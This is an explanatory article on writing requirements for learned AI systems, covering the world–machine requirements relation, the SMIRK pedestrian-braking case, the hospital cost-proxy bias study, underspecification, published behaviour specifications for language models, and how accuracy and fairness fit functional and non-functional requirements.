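# Writing requirements for AI systems: intended function, design method, failure modes and the limits of trustworthy output

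## What a requirement is, and what changes when a system is learned from data

A requirement is a statement of what must be true in the world, or what a system must do, for the system to serve its purpose. Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering concerned with finding out what people need from a system, writing it down precisely enough to check, and revising it when the need or the surroundings change. A system's design is separate from its requirements and describes how the builders will meet them. Programmers write the behaviour of conventional software as code, but in most current AI systems a training procedure derives the behaviour from examples. This makes it harder to state exactly what the system must do and to show that it does it.

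### The world and the machine

Many courses in the field teach a scheme that the software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson developed in the 1990s. It separates the machine, which is the computer and software to be built, from the environment, which is the part of the world where people will notice and judge the machine's effects. For a lift controller, as Jackson explains in *The meaning of requirements* (1997), the environment includes the shaft, motor, doors, buttons and passengers. Zave writes that requirements concern only the environment. The customer wants the lift to come when a passenger presses a button, and doesn't care what happens in the controller's memory.

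Requirements engineering uses three kinds of statement. A requirement, R, states something people want to be true of the environment once the machine is running. A domain assumption, D, is a claim about how the environment behaves whatever the machine does, for instance that a lift car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds of its motor switching on. A specification, S, describes what the machine must do, and it may mention only events at the boundary, which the machine can sense or cause. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a page of course definitions drawn from Zave and Jackson's 1997 paper "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering", borrows terms from grammar, calling R and S optative (they express wishes) and D indicative (it expresses supposed facts).

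The three belong together in one relation:

D, S ⊨ R

The symbol ⊨ means "entails", so whenever the domain assumptions hold and the machine meets the specification, the requirement holds too. Jackson, who writes E where later authors write D, insists that R must follow from the assumptions and the specification "with no further knowledge of the environment". Any assumption the argument depends on must therefore appear in D, where somebody can check it.

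The requirements researcher Axel van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, works through the case of a car that releases its own handbrake. Slightly simplified, it runs like this:

- R: the handbrake comes off when, and only when, the driver wants to set off.
- S: the controller switches the brake signal to "off" when, and only when, the engine-speed signal reads "up".
- D: both signals match the physical engine and brake; the engine speeds up when, and only when, the driver presses the accelerator; and the driver presses the accelerator when, and only when, he or she wants to set off.

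No sensor can read the driver's wishes, so S uses engine speed as a stand-in, and D contains the assumptions that link the two. R follows if all these assumptions hold, but one is false, because engine speed also rises when the air conditioner starts. If a driver is parked on a hot day with the engine running and the air conditioner starts, the handbrake releases. The controller has met its specification. The mistake is in D, so a tester who compares the controller with S will find no fault, however many cases they try. Van Lamsweerde suggests either making the rule depend on the air conditioner as well, or replacing engine speed with a button the driver presses.

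Mistakes of this kind have contributed to deaths. In September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. Its computer held back the wing spoilers and reverse thrust, which help the aircraft brake, until it sensed that both main landing-gear legs had compressed under the aircraft's weight. That rule works if an aircraft on the runway always rests on both legs. This one touched down very lightly, and the left leg did not compress. *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report* says this delayed the two systems by about nine seconds. The aircraft ran off the runway and caught fire, and two people died. Investigators ranked the crew's decisions first among the causes and the braking logic lower, but Easterbrook (2004), in the introductory text *What are requirements?*, counts the late deployment as a major factor.

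The pattern may be general in aviation. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) state in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. They trace all the accidents to requirements that failed to deal with some hazard, sometimes because the engineers had described the environment wrongly. The claim is sweeping and they give no tally of accidents to support it, but they have spent decades working on the assurance of critical systems.

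### Functions, qualities and constraints

Jackson's scheme sorts statements by whether they apply in the world or at the machine's boundary. Working documents also sort them by subject.

A functional requirement specifies which outputs or actions the system must produce for which inputs or situations. One of Jackson's examples is "The system must produce a monthly report of outstanding debts." A non-functional requirement concerns a quality of the system, such as its reliability, speed, fairness or security. An example from the same list is that an operator interface "must be easy to learn." A design constraint deliberately restricts how the builders may make the system, for a stated reason. Easterbrook imagines a customer who will maintain the software after delivery and employs only Java programmers, and who can therefore properly insist that the builders write it in Java.

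The term "non-functional" does not cover everything about how a system is built, though it misleads people into thinking so. How easy an interface is to learn, for example, does not depend on the programming language, and anyone can measure it by timing a few newcomers. Teaching material sometimes blurs this distinction. Carnegie Mellon University's 2023 lecture *Gathering Requirements* includes under quality requirements how the system should "operate and be built", so it lists development budgets and code quality with response time, security and fairness. Readers cannot tell from such a list which requirements would still apply to a completely different design. Response time and fairness would, but a rule about code style might not if the new design contained hardly any code.

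### A brake that learned from pictures

SMIRK, a learned emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, has an unusually complete set of public documents. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes the system, which was developed in a Swedish collaboration between researchers and industry. It is meant to help drivers on country roads by braking when the car is about to hit someone. Radar detects an object ahead, and the software calculates the time left before a collision. If that time is short, a neural network (a kind of model that learns from examples) examines the part of the camera image where the radar found the object and decides whether it is a pedestrian. A further check looks for images unlike anything in the training data, so that the system can reject them. When a pedestrian is in the way, SMIRK applies the brakes at full power. It runs only in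 a simulator, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle. They built it for study and published the code, the images and the safety case, which is the structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe.

SMIRK's top-level requirement is to brake "if and only if collision with a pedestrian on collision course is imminent". In Zave and Jackson's terms this is an R, a statement about a car and a person on a road. The machine has no direct access to either; it receives radar returns and pixels and can send a brake signal, so S has to relate that signal to those inputs. D has to include, among other things, that pedestrians show up on the radar and that pictures of them differ in some usable way from pictures of traffic cones. Borg and colleagues call both R and S statements "requirements". Their document largely follows IEEE 830, an older standard for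 requirements documents that, as Easterbrook notes, does not separate requirements from specifications.

Part of S is easy to write. A programmer can put "if the object is a pedestrian and the time to collision is short, brake" into a few lines of code. But nobody knows how to write the part that recognises the pedestrian. It would have to identify people of every build and posture, in any clothing and light, from the brightness of individual pixels. There are too many cases to list, because even an image of 20 by 20 dots, each black or white, can take 2^400 forms, a number with 121 digits.

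So the builders train a model, which here means a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. The function takes in the numbers that make up an image and outputs other numbers, which in SMIRK's case give the position of a possible pedestrian and a confidence score. People first collect images and mark where the pedestrians are. A training program then runs the model on those images, measures how far its outputs are from the marks, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. The trained model is the function with the final parameter values. People chose the images, the marks, the measure of error and the general form of the function, but no one wrote the rule by which a particular image counts as a pedestrian, and no one can simply read that rule from the parameters.

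The training set consists of the images that the program uses to adjust the parameters. A model can score well on these images by fitting their accidental features, so developers keep back a test set, which plays no part in adjusting the parameters, and count the errors there. The test score can still be too favourable, because if developers try twenty versions and keep the one that scores best, they have fitted their choice to that particular test set. The assurance method that Borg and colleagues followed addresses this by requiring both internal test data for use during development and separate verification data that must not influence training in any way.

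A system that answers a yes-or-no question, as SMIRK does, can be wrong in two ways. A false positive occurs when the model reports a pedestrian but the object on collision course is an animal or a traffic cone. The car then brakes hard unnecessarily, which the developers call "braking for ghosts". This violates the "only if" half of SMIRK's requirement. A false negative occurs when the model misses a real pedestrian, which violates the "if" half. Developers can usually reduce one type of error by accepting more of the other. For example, they can lower the confidence score at which the system treats an object as a person, to get fewer false negatives but more false positives.

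Error counts from a test set are evidence about inputs that resemble the test set. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data the model receives in use. It can arise because someone moves the system to a new place or because the world changes, as when customers' tastes no longer match last year's sales records. Any real road would be a severe shift for SMIRK, since all its training images came from a simulator. Borg and colleagues found that simulated data particularly limited the value of their negative examples, the images of things that are not pedestrians.

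### The same relation with a learned machine

Learning a system from data does not change R. People crossing a road want the car to stop, whether a programmer wrote the brake's behaviour or a training program derived it. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) applies the relation D, S ⊨ R to learned systems and finds both S and D weakened. S is often incomplete because the behaviour comes from data and no one has spelled it out. D is often unstated and depends on which situations the data contained. A system may then satisfy R under its builders' assumptions but violate it under others that are just as legitimate.

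They demonstrated this on a simulated braking system with a learned pedestrian detector and an ordinary hand-written brake controller. An automatic search varied the weather and the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction of crossing to find cases in which the car failed to brake properly. It found failures with children, who look small to the camera, with people crossing from left to right, and in bad weather. The system's success depended on something close to the assumption that pedestrians are adults who cross from the right, which no engineer would write into a list of domain assumptions. In a hand-built system, someone could have written down and questioned a false assumption like the one about the air conditioner, but an assumption that enters through the choice of training images can go unnoticed until a search or an accident exposes it.

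Bennaceur and colleagues distinguish three responses to a discovered failure. The developers can change the machine, perhaps with more pictures of children or a lower detection threshold. They can restate the requirement to capture more precisely what people need. Or they can narrow the domain assumptions, which suits a case like extreme fog, where it may be unreasonable to expect the system to work. SMIRK's developers kept their domain very small from the start.

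Showing that the machine meets S also becomes harder. With the handbrake, an engineer can read the controller's code and reason about every case. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that such a demonstration depends on understanding how the implementation works in every circumstance, which is "seldom feasible for learned behaviours". Engineers mostly have to run the model on many inputs and count the errors instead. The resulting error rate fits awkwardly with ⊨, which either holds or does not. SMIRK's top-level requirement is absolute, but the numerical targets for its neural network allow a small share of mistakes, so meeting the targets does not guarantee the requirement, even if every domain assumption is true. Van Lamsweerde, who was not writing about learned systems, had already noted that satisfaction arguments become much more complicated when requirements take the form "in at least X%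 of the cases", and that engineers had little support for handling them. A team can rewrite R as a rate of failure that the people at risk would accept. It can also add a separate guard that checks the system's behaviour as it runs and whose own correctness engineers can establish with much more confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend such a guard for any component that offers only weak assurance.

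## Separating what the system is for from how it is built

Requirements writers have to write R, the statement of what people want to be true in the world, without including the design. This is hard for a learned system because they usually have a model, a dataset and a training method in mind before they start, and tend to describe the purpose in those terms.

### The separation test

Suppose a hospital group writes: "The system shall use a neural network trained on insurance claims to predict which patients will cost most next year, so that nurses can give them extra help." This mixes a purpose with a method. A writer can separate the two by asking whether a different method could serve the same purpose. An experienced nurse could read patients' notes and pick out those who need extra help, without a neural network, insurance claims or a prediction of costs. So the purpose is to find patients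 who need extra help, and the rest of the sentence describes the design.

Some design details should stay in the requirements document all the same. Perhaps the group's lawyers allow the system to process claims but not doctors' notes. "The system shall use only claims data" is then a design constraint, and it stays with its reason beside it. If nobody can give a reason for the neural network, it moves to the design document, where the engineers can change it without asking the hospital. The procedure has four steps:

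1. Mark every word in the statement that refers to the inside of the system, such as an algorithm, a training set, a training objective or an architecture.
2. Imagine a quite different method that would give people what they need, and ask whether it would satisfy the statement as written.
3. If it would not, move the marked words into the design, or keep them as a design constraint if there is a good reason to restrict the builders.
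4. Record that reason, so that a later reader can tell when it no longer applies.

Systems engineers have long had a rule for separating what a system must do from how it is built. The International Council on Systems Engineering's (INCOSE) *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023) advises writers to avoid stating implementation in a requirement "unless there is rationale for constraining the design" (rule R31, "Solution Free"). Another rule keeps phrases such as "reason for" out of the requirement sentence. The reason can go in the attributes, the supporting information attached to each requirement.

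Whether a detail counts as implementation depends on what the requirement is about. INCOSE's characteristic C2, "Appropriate", requires the amount of detail to suit the level of the entity that the requirement refers to. The owner of a building doesn't care what kind of motor drives the lift, but the firm that makes the motor's bearings has to know. So in step 2, "a quite different method" means a different way of building the thing that the sentence's subject names.

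### How the training data got into SMIRK's requirements

SMIRK's top-level requirement (SYS-SAF-REQ1) is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. It passes the test easily because a car could meet it with cameras, laser scanners, or a human operating the brake.

To turn this into something that machine-learning engineers could work from, Borg and colleagues first held a workshop on how the system could cause harm. They identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which carries a high risk of death, although the driver can still brake. Or it might brake for a ghost, which can also kill, and which the driver has no chance to counteract. They then wrote a requirement against each hazard. Both apply to the pedestrian recognition component, the part of the software that judges the camera images:

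- SYS-ML-REQ1: the component must identify pedestrians "in all valid scenarios" when the radar tracker reports less than four seconds to a collision.
- SYS-ML-REQ2: the component "shall reject false positive input that does not resemble the training data".

SYS-ML-REQ1 deals with the "if" in the top-level requirement and SYS-ML-REQ2 with the "only if".

SYS-ML-REQ1 mentions a radar and a figure of four seconds, neither of which appears at the top level. Both are acceptable here. The radar is outside the recognition component and supplies its input, so any replacement component would have to work with it too. The developers recorded that they took the four-second figure from an earlier system whose architecture they followed, and that they checked it against braking distances at different speeds.

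SYS-ML-REQ2 fails the test. A recogniser built entirely from hand-written rules about the shape and movement of human bodies might never mistake a traffic cone for a person, but nobody could say whether it met the requirement, because it would have no training data to compare inputs with.

Read literally, SYS-ML-REQ2 also fails to cover a car that brakes for a cylinder on the road, though the top-level requirement plainly forbids it. SYS-ML-REQ2 describes only SMIRK's automatic check for images unlike the training data, and the training data includes cylinders. The developers added them to reduce false positives. They made up only 0.23% of the images, but experiments showed that they were essential for training the detector to distinguish pedestrians from simple shapes. The requirement omits SMIRK's other defences against ghost braking, which are these cylinder images and some hand-written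 sanity rules, for example that pedestrians do not fly.

That check can also reject real pedestrians, which is not clear from the wording. An image can be unfamiliar because it shows a traffic cone or because it shows an unfamiliar kind of person. On the developers' verification data, the check cut false positives within 80 metres from 330 to 23, but it raised the number of missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. In Borg and colleagues' breakdown by type of pedestrian, misses over all distances rose from 74 to 87 for women and from 54 to 2,600 for men. The only man in the verification data was a construction worker, and the only men in the training images wore casual or business clothes. The check seems to have rejected him because he did not resemble the training data.

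The developers' internal test set contained no construction worker, and on it the check added only 20 misses within 80 metres. Even with the extra misses, the system missed 3.2% of pedestrians within 50 metres, below its limit of 7%. These figures count single images. SMIRK began to brake in all 25 simulated drives towards a pedestrian, including the four with the construction worker. Still, a team that had only SYS-ML-REQ2 would have no reason to see the rejection of the construction worker as a side effect that needed monitoring.

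A better wording was already in the project's test plan. One test case says that when the radar reports a basic shape less than four seconds away, the component does not identify a pedestrian. This makes no mention of training data. Extended from basic shapes to everything that might be in the road, it becomes:

*For each object that the radar tracker reports with a time to collision under four seconds, the pedestrian recognition component shall report a pedestrian only if the object is a pedestrian.*

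This covers cylinders, and the hand-written recogniser could satisfy it. The check for unfamiliar images moves into the design.

C2 does provide a reasonable case for the original wording, though. The international standard for requirements engineering, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018), notes that requirements "exist at different levels in the system structure". It also defines a derived requirement as one that engineers deduce from the way they have organised the system into a particular solution. Once SMIRK's architects had decided to include a check for unfamiliar images, whoever built that check needed a requirement for it. The check's own function is to spot images unlike the training data, and engineers could achieve that in several ways. The mistake in SYS-ML-REQ2 is that it applies to the whole recognition component, which contains the detector, the check and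 the sanity rules, when it should apply only to the check.

There is also a good safety reason for such a check. Testers can try cones and pyramids, but nobody can list everything that a detector might take for a person, so it makes sense to require that the component not act on anything too far from what its developers have tried. That would justify a design constraint, but Borg and colleagues instead recorded that SYS-ML-REQ2 motivates their project's primary contribution, the check itself. This is a fair reason in a research project, but it would not help a later team decide what to do when the check starts rejecting road workers.

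The tidy solution is to keep both statements and link them, with the method-free requirement as the parent. The child requirement is that the check shall flag images unlike the training data, along with the safety reason for doing so. A team that later replaces the check can delete the child and keep the parent.

SMIRK's developers already treat the training data in much this way. One data requirement is for images of pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres. The hand-written recogniser would need no such images, so this requirement restricts the method. The developers list the data requirements separately and use a matrix to link each one to the safety or performance requirements it serves. The US Food and Drug Administration similarly has manufacturers describe a medical device and its model under separate headings.

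### An algorithm that looked for need and found cost

The hospital group's statement is close to one that real health systems acted on. In the 2010s many ran programmes that gave extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and they used commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, health systems applied tools of this kind to about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product.

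They obtained a large academic hospital's records from 2013 to 2015, which covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white. For each patient they had the algorithm's risk score and, separately, diagnoses and test results that showed how ill the patient was. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was in the top 3%. The algorithm did not use race as an input. If it had measured need equally well for everyone, Black and white patients with the same score would have been about equally ill.

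At the score for automatic selection, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients, an average of 4.8 against 3.8. When Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a selection that gave equally ill patients equal priority, the Black share of those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The cause was the training objective, which was to predict how much each patient would cost in the following year. The algorithm did this about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had poorer access to care and so received less of it.

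The algorithm used cost as a proxy for need, just as the system in the handbrake example used engine speed as a proxy for the driver's wish to set off. This relied on the domain assumption that sicker patients receive more care and therefore cost more, which failed more often for Black patients. If the requirement had been "predict next year's costs", the algorithm would have satisfied it, and no test against that requirement would have revealed the problem. The researchers found it because they judged the algorithm against the programme's purpose.

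Changing the method then reduced the bias considerably. The researchers trained new versions on the same patients with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring group when the target was cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on a national dataset of about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Working with the researchers, it tried a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

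Cost had some merit as a target, because programmes like this exist partly to save money, and costs are easy to get from insurance records, while illness is hard to define. A health system that wanted to find its most expensive patients could have made cost the requirement, but it would have had to say so, and its doctors might have objected. Writing the purpose without the method makes people decide whether they want to find the most expensive patients or the sickest.

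### Equal scores, different models

The hospital algorithm had the wrong training target, but a model with the right target and a good test score can still be the wrong model.

Training usually starts from random parameter values and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models. Developers normally ignore this because the models' test scores are nearly the same. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out test data but behave differently in use.

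In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier, changing only the random starting point. The copies scored almost identically on the ordinary test set. On pixelated versions of the same kind of image, their scores spread more than ten times as widely, although on some other altered images the spread hardly grew. In another experiment, they trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The models' results were similar on test images from familiar cameras but varied much more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data, so a clinic could not have used the ordinary test scores to decide which model to buy.

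A test score measures only some of what people need from a system, and the rest is left to chance. If the clinics use five kinds of camera, the requirements have to state that the system works with each one, and somebody has to test that it does. This test also helps developers choose between models with the same score. Without such a requirement, they will choose one without knowing what other properties it has.

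### Whether the data are the specification

Some researchers doubt that function and method can be kept apart in a learned system. In his lecture slides *RE for AI*, the software engineer Daniel Berry (2021) gives the example "Return only images that contain stop signs." This requirement is easy to understand, but, as with SMIRK's pedestrians, nobody can turn it into a written rule. Berry therefore argues that the specification of a learned machine includes its training data.

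Christian Kästner, another software engineer, goes further in the essay *Machine Learning is Requirements Engineering* (2020). Kästner regards the learned model as a kind of specification, which training derives from data much as an analyst derives one from customer interviews. On this view, a wrong output means that the specification fits people's needs poorly. It is not a bug in the usual sense, because the model has not departed from any specification.

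Both arguments are persuasive about S, the description of what the machine must do. In SMIRK's pedestrian detector, the marked images take the place of the missing rule. But neither argument makes R unnecessary. Kästner's relies on R, because a model can fit a need badly only if there is a need. Berry says a specification must contain much more than data, including how well humans do the task and how much each kind of error matters.

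Berry's own main example, a stop-sign recogniser used for two jobs, shows why data can't be enough to determine the requirements. In one job, it sorts through thousands of pictures and people check its selection afterwards, so false positives are tedious but harmless. In the other, it tells a self-driving car when to stop, and false positives could cause rear-end collisions. The two jobs have very different requirements, and nobody could discover that by studying the pictures.

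People also correct data, and they need some standard to correct it by. Borg and colleagues describe a test image in which the simulator had drawn a large box around a pedestrian, apparently because a single pixel of the person was visible well below the arm. The detector drew a smaller box, and the two overlapped so little that the scoring rule counted the detection as a false positive. The developers called the simulator's box "questionable" and pointed out that if the person had been on a collision course, braking would have been right. They judged the data by the top-level requirement. In the hospital case, the cost records were accurate. If data were the specification, the algorithm would have been correct, and its manufacturer would have had nothing to fix.

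Data is more accurately treated as evidence of what people want. It may be the best evidence available, because thousands of labelled pictures show what a pedestrian looks like better than any paragraph could. It therefore deserves the care engineers give a specification, with reviews, version numbers and links to the requirements it serves. But when the data conflicts with the stated purpose, the purpose should take priority.

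### Behaviour specifications for language models

Large language models first learn from enormous amounts of text that people wrote for other reasons, and few would call it a specification of how a chatbot should behave. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a long document describing how they intend their models to behave.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's Model Spec as "an interface, not an implementation". The Model Spec leaves out details such as training recipes because these may change when the desired behaviour does not. This is the same idea as the separation test.

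The essay also mentions a rule that mixed purpose and method. The Spec used to advise models to show their working before answering hard problems that needed calculation. OpenAI classes this with rules that make up for a model's limited intelligence, and says that newer models learn the habit during training. If the purpose was to get correct answers, the rule described a method and became unnecessary when the method changed. If users also want working they can check, showing it is a separate requirement and should stay. Step 4 matters because anyone retiring such a rule needs to know which purpose it had.

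Another part of the Spec restricts the training method. OpenAI says it intends to optimise responses for the benefit of users, not for revenue or for time on the site that does users no good. This constraint is worth stating separately from the required behaviour, because two chatbots could pass the same behavioural tests even if one company had rewarded its model for keeping people online.

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents it as guidance for models that must use judgement in situations their instructions do not cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care, and says the update drops much of the detailed guidance on style.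 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, adds that OpenAI says its present models do not yet fully reflect the new text and that it is exploring new training methods to close the gap.

A company can only admit to such a gap if it has stated the intended behaviour separately from the training. OpenAI gave four reasons for the gap in its March essay. Training may lag behind a new version of the Spec or accidentally teach something that contradicts it, and it can never cover every situation. A model may also give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. This last reason closely resembles underspecification. To track the gap, OpenAI released a set of test scenarios that covers as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples.

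The Spec also contains examples of what its principles mean in practice. OpenAI says these should usually involve a hard case near the point where the right answer changes. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) considers the October version much like its predecessor in philosophy and practice. He complains, however, that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so do not show what the Spec requires in difficult cases. If that is right, the new examples have the same weakness as a training set made up of easy images.

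Anthropic's constitution also states how its Claude models are intended to behave. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith concede that the models may fall short of this and promise that Anthropic will be open about where they do. OpenAI writes the Spec primarily for people, while Askell and Carlsmith write primarily for Claude. Their text is also part of the method for building Claude, because Anthropic uses it directly in training. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that this includes generating artificial training data and ranking the model's responses.

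Askell and Carlsmith mostly explain what they want from Claude and why, and keep strict rules to a minimum, though they accept that clear rules would make violations easier to identify. They prefer explanation for two main reasons. They think Claude is capable enough to use its own judgement, and that training on a few well-understood rules combined with good judgement generalises better than training on unexplained rules. They worry, for instance, that a model trained always to recommend professional help, even when this does not serve the person, might learn to care more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to.

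Under the separation test, "Claude should be honest" would still apply whatever the training method. The preference for explanation over rules would apply only in part, because the argument about generalisation would no longer hold if Anthropic found a way of training in which bare rules worked just as well. Anthropic has recorded its reasons, in line with R31. But unless it also explains changes to the wording, outsiders cannot tell whether it wants different behaviour from Claude or has found a better way to teach the same behaviour.

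## Functional and non-functional requirements in learned systems

A writer who has separated a system's purpose from its method still has to state how well the system must serve that purpose. Requirements documents traditionally separate functional requirements, which state what a system does, from non-functional requirements, which state how well it does it. This works for a payroll program, where "multiply the hours by the hourly rate" needs no accuracy rate because everyone expects the program to do it correctly every time and would consider it broken if it got 7% of wages wrong.

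SMIRK's requirement to identify pedestrians "in all valid scenarios" reads the same way, but no one can expect a trained detector never to miss one. Its developers therefore added figures, including an accuracy of 93% for pedestrians within 80 metres. Without figures, nobody could tell whether a detector that misses one person in fifty, or one in three, is good enough. The requirement now covers both what the system does and how well it does it, and people disagree about whether it is functional or non-functional.

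### Where accuracy belongs

Vogelsang and Borg (2019), in *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, treat accuracy as a functional requirement. They interviewed four data scientists, two in research and two in industry, for about an hour each. The most experienced told them, "I consider predictive power as functional requirement." Vogelsang and Borg agree that this is true in practice, because a model becomes useful only above a certain level of performance.

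Another of their interviewees gave an example that shows why the function and the figure have to be specified together. Suppose a program has to find the errors in a dataset where 10% of the entries are wrong. A program that marks every entry as correct is 90% accurate but finds no errors. The figure has to measure the intended function, so here it should be the share of real errors that the program finds.

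*Non-functional requirements for machine learning* (Habibullah, Gay and Horkoff, 2023) lists accuracy as a quality, alongside security, privacy and maintainability. This is also reasonable, because accuracy can change while the function stays the same. For example, a bank can retrain its fraud detector to catch more fraud without changing what the detector is for.

Li, Horkoff and colleagues (2014), writing about software in general, offer a way to reconcile the two views. They treat a non-functional requirement as a requirement on a quality, which can be how well the system fulfils another requirement. On this account, "93% within 80 metres" specifies how well the system must fulfil "identify pedestrians" and has no meaning without that requirement.

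In the slides for her keynote *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, subtitled "Non-functional Requirements as Core Functions", Horkoff (2022) classes the numerical targets that machine-learning teams work towards as non-functional requirements. She also quotes Wan and colleagues, who observed that such measures make up most of the requirements for learned systems. If both points are right, most requirements for learned systems are non-functional. Vonderhaar, Elvira and colleagues (2025) give non-functional requirements a similarly central role in *Exploring Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning via a Product Case Study*. They wrote 23 non-functional requirements and 151 functional ones for one product, and they describe the functional requirements as implementing the non-functional ones.

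Confusion over what counts as a "non-functional requirement" predates machine learning. Glinz (2007) surveyed definitions of the term and found that, after more than 20 years of use, authors still defined it differently and divided it into different subtypes. Whether a requirement counted as non-functional could also depend on its wording. "Only authorised staff shall see patients' records" looks like a security quality, while "the system shall ask for a password before showing a patient's record" looks like a function, though both may serve the same need. Accuracy is hard to classify in much the same way as response time, which is arguably part of a system's behaviour but which, as Glinz notes, most publications class as non-functional.

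The overlap persists in international standards. ISO/IEC 25010, a general model of software quality, has eight main characteristics in the edition that SMIRK's developers used. One is "functional suitability", so the model treats doing the right thing as a quality. ISO/IEC 25059 adapts the model to AI systems. Habibullah (2025), in the doctoral thesis *Non-Functional Requirements for Machine Learning Systems*, reports that this standard also has eight main qualities, divided into narrower ones. Maintainability, for example, covers modularity, reusability, modifiability, analysability and testability. The first edition of ISO/IEC 25059, from 2023, also adds narrower qualities for AI, such as robustness under reliability and transparency under usability.

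Whether accuracy is labelled functional or non-functional matters less than how the label affects the work. If the accuracy figure is in a separate chapter, a team can build "pedestrian detection", mark it as finished and leave meeting the figure for later. One respondent to the survey by Habibullah and colleagues complained that engineers care about function and "unluckily" not about quality. It is safest to put the function and its accuracy figure in one requirement, or to link them so that nobody can accept one without the other.

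Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, proposes a form of specification that needs no such division. It consists of an evaluation dataset D, a set of measures m₁, m₂ and so on, and a threshold τ for each measure. A version c of the system, meaning a particular combination of code, data and trained model, is acceptable if

mⱼ(B(c), D) ≤ τⱼ for every j

Here B(c) is the behaviour of that version, and ≤ stands for whichever direction is better, so accuracy must be at least its threshold and response time must be at most its threshold. Accuracy, speed, cost and fairness are all treated this way, and a version has to meet every threshold. The scheme still depends on a functional requirement, because someone has to decide which answers in the evaluation dataset are right. It also suits only qualities that people can measure by running the system on a dataset,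 which leaves out much of maintainability.

### Fairness in the data, the model and the whole system

"The system shall be fair" is incomplete in another way, because it could apply to several parts of a learned system. Habibullah, Gay and Horkoff (2022), in *Non-Functional Requirements for Machine Learning*, considered 19 qualities and asked which of them could apply to the training data, the learning algorithm, the model, its results and the whole system. They concluded that all 19 could apply to the whole system and 11 to the training data. Fairness could apply to all five parts, but repeatability only to the results and the whole system. They relied on their own experience and on the titles and abstracts of papers, and Horkoff's slides label the exercise "very subjective". The distinction is still useful, as SMIRK shows. Fairness between men and women could lead to three requirements:

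- **Data:** the training images shall show men and women in an equally wide range of clothing, including work clothes.
- **Model:** the share of pedestrians that the recognition component misses shall be about the same for men and women.
- **Whole system:** the car shall brake as reliably for men as for women.

SMIRK would have failed the data requirement because its training images included no construction workers. The model's results depend on whether the tester includes the check for unfamiliar images. The detector alone missed fewer men than women, but with the check switched on, the component missed far more men, apparently because the check rejected the construction worker. The car still began to brake in every simulated drive. It processes about ten images a second as it approaches a person, so it can miss the person in several images and still brake.

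A team that tested only the detector, or only the drives, would have found nothing wrong and would have missed that the system had much less margin for error with the construction worker than with other people. The hospital algorithm shows the reverse pattern, because the programme that used its cost records and cost predictions was unfair even though nothing was wrong with either.

Nobody seems to have a dependable way to calculate one level from another. Horkoff and her colleagues interviewed 19 people from five companies working on automated driving, and found no formula for predicting the quality of a model or a driving function from the quality of the data. It therefore makes sense to write the requirement for the whole system first, since harm to people occurs at that level. The targets for the model and data are then educated guesses about what will meet that requirement, and the team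 has to test all three.

Vogelsang and Borg suggest making data requirements a new class of requirement, but one of their interviewees said, "You could try, but it won't help", because data scientists have to make the most of whatever data they have. Whether that is true depends on whether the project can get new data. SMIRK's developers made their images in a simulator, so they could add pictures of construction workers, but a bank can't get different loan records for the past ten years. A written data requirement still helps the bank, which can use it to see what is missing and decide whether to look for another source.

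One interviewee also recommended requiring variety in the data over quantity, because a thousand more cases of a common disease will not teach a model to recognise a rare one. Another warned against using data that an organisation also uses to monitor the people who supply it. In one project, staff had entered whatever satisfied their employer's incentive scheme, and the model seemed to work well during development but was useless in practice.

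### How SMIRK's developers ranked ten qualities

No team can give every quality the same attention. Borg and colleagues took the eight characteristics in ISO/IEC 25010, added interpretability and fairness, and gave each a priority.

| Quality | Priority | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Functional suitability | High | Even a prototype has to meet the needs it is meant for |
| Reliability | High | It is the motive for building a safety case |
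| Fairness | High | It mainly affects the requirements on data |
| Performance efficiency | Medium | The system has to process images and brake in time |
| Maintainability | Medium | Future projects will build on the prototype |
| Interpretability | Medium | Machine learning makes the system harder to understand |
| Compatibility | Low | Working alongside other driver aids can wait |
| Usability | Low | Drivers do not operate the system directly |
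| Security | Low | The safety standard they followed excludes deliberate attacks |
| Portability | Low | A move to other simulators or to physical models can wait |

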